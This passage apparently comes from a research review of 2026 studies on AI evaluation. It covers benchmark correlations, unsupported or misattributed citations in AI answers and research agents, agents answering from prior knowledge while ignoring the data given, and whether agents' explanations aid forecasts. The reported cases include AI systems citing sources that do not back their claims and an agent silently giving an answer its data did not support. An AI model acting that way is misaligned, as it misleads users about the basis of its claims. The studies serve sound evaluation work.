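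The results vary more across different kinds of task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by accuracy on several benchmarks. Correlations between pairs of rankings ran from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.34 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Other collections of tests agree more closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found high correlations among most of ten benchmarks, apart from one made up of two-choice questions. It still recommends checking that ability carries over between two benchmarks unless their designs are clearly similar.

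Much of the agreement may arise because some models are better at almost everything. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared scores on tests of common sense with performance on tasks that should need it. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after allowing for the models' size, family and scores on other tests. Commonsense scores did help predict performance on some of the tasks for unfamiliar families of models, so they probably provide some information that the other measures don't.

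Carry-over can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), transcripts of models working on coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted their maths and science ability about as well as maths and science transcripts did. Maths and science transcripts predicted coding ability badly, with 18 and 11 times the error of coding transcripts. Perhaps long practical tasks draw on more abilities than a typical maths question. If so, a user learns more about a model's other abilities from a successful program than from a correct maths answer.

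All these studies compare models with one another. A high correlation means that the best model at maths is likely to be among the best at history, but every model could still be far worse at history than at maths. So none of these correlations can replace the 30% in the worked example.

### Correct answers with failed citations

Citations give the clearest evidence that a correct answer can come with false claims. An assistant that cites a web page is asserting that the page supports its statement, and researchers can check this separately from whether the statement is true.

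Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. It ran more than 4,000 difficult factual queries and had AI models judge whether each answer was right and whether the cited pages supported each claim. In early 2026, about 91% of the Overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported about two thirds of the individual claims.

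Answers also got better while their support got worse. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint from The New York Times, gives Oumi's figures before and after Google upgraded the underlying model:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85% | 91% |
| Right answers that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

A claim without support in the cited page may still be true, so the study doesn't show that a third of the claims were false. Google objected that the questions contain errors and are unlike what people search for. Oumi checked its AI judges by hand only on small samples, and it couldn't see everything that Google's system had read. But these problems would have to affect the results from the two dates differently to explain why support fell as accuracy rose.

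An answer can also be wrong even when it links to a good source. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

Tools that search and cite scientific papers have similar problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models that write research reports and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations of real sources in answers to open biomedical questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly in 47%, and not at all in 16%. The study detected no link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. A link may still exist, but this result gives readers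 little reason to trust an answer's references just because the answer looks sound.

Search makes citations much more reliable. In *MagTrace* (2026), which concerns the magnetic properties of materials, a system without search scored 0.43 on a measure of whether its cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A system with a single search scored 0.81, and a full search agent scored 0.87. When the system without search cited a paper with an abstract to check, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems that divide the work among several agents. The system built on smaller models made unsupported claims at every stage. In the two systems built on stronger models, the coordinating agent's main failure was missing or incomplete citations.

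A wrong citation can be more serious than a broken link. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used other catalysts or starting materials. A chemist who followed the plan would succeed, and might then believe something false about those papers.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found a similar split when models judged whether anyone had already studied a question. Models sometimes described a cited paper as a near match when it wasn't. In 58–90% of these errors, depending on the system, the model still correctly concluded that the question was open.

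### Correct answers that didn't come from the evidence given

A source can support an answer that the model would have given without it. To test for this, *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered a value in a cited passage and checked whether the model repeated the new value or the old one. In 1.2% to 15.7% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, the answer didn't come from the passage. An earlier study reported 12% to 57%, but it used a different test that was partly designed to provoke the behaviour. These are deletion tests like Psillos's, applied to the evidence instead of a posit.

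The method is easy to get wrong. The first version of the experiment in *Cited but Unused* gave rates of 12% to 22%, partly because some passage titles still contained the old value.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran a stricter test on AI agents that analyse biological data. For each of 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another with evidence for a different answer.

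Agents running on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time without any data. The figure fell to 41% when Zhang and Li counted a right answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent, asked to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered PECAM1 anyway.

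That answer is right, and biologists have good evidence for it. But it isn't a finding from this dataset, and a reader who took it as one would count one old result as two pieces of evidence. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could mostly analyse the data, but their prior knowledge seems to have interfered.

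Most runs that kept the old answer despite reversed evidence never mentioned a conflict. Keeping the answer is somewhat excusable, because a scientist might reasonably distrust a dataset that contradicts well-established biology, and a multiple-choice question pushes the agent to pick something.

### Do an agent's explanations help to predict results?

Research agents also explain why they expect an experiment to work. The experiment may succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation, even though its success naturally leads people to believe it. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) tests explanations more directly by checking whether they help anyone forecast what will happen.

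The experiments were small changes to machine-learning models, such as a different way of encoding molecules for a model that predicts toxicity. An agent wrote an explanation of each planned change. A language model then forecast the effect under three conditions:

- with only a description of the situation and the planned change;
- with the description and the agent's explanation;
- with the description and an explanation written for another case.

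If the explanations say something useful about the case at hand, forecasts should be best with the matching one. Ning and colleagues fixed their main forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The average errors were:

| Experiments | Cases | Description only | Matching explanation | Another case's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled learning tasks (percentage points of accuracy) | 120 | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
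| Toxicity prediction (change in AUC) | 72 | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| Varied prediction tasks (change in a skill score) | 144 | 0.0843 | 0.0917 | 0.0844 |

No difference between the matching explanation and the plain description was large enough to rule out chance. On a second measure in the controlled tasks, the matching explanation beat an explanation from another case but did not clearly beat the description. In those tasks, the agents predicted an improvement in 109 of the 111 cases where their explanations stated a direction. They were right 65 times, and always predicting improvement would have been right 64 times.

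The explanations made forecasts more consistent. On the toxicity tasks, two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64.5% less with the matching explanation than with none. But an explanation from another case reduced the difference by 59.1%, and neither kind of explanation made the forecasts noticeably more accurate. Someone who asked the forecaster twice and took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

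Ning and colleagues also checked that their forecaster could use a good explanation. For 40 further tasks, they wrote a true note about the hidden relationship in the data, which strongly suggested whether the change would help. The average error fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8 with the true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. So the lack of a confirmed gain can't be because the forecaster ignores explanations altogether, though the agents' own explanations rarely contained such a strong clue.

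The study's comparison could easily miss a real benefit in the toxicity and varied tasks, because the "other case" was the same task and the same change with a different random seed, and its explanation often fitted nearly as well. In the varied tasks, the program that extracted the explanations returned any content in only 66 of 144 cases. When Ning and colleagues later gave a cheaper model the full text of every explanation, the error was still about the same (0.0831, against 0.0826 with the description).

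The forecasts were also poor to begin with. In the varied tasks, the average of two forecasts from the description had an error of 0.0837, slightly worse than the 0.0834 from always predicting no change. The requested forecasters all came from the DeepSeek V4 family of models, which also wrote the explanations. A better forecaster might benefit more from the explanations, and so might one asked about laboratory experiments, where an account of the mechanism can rule out more of the possible results.
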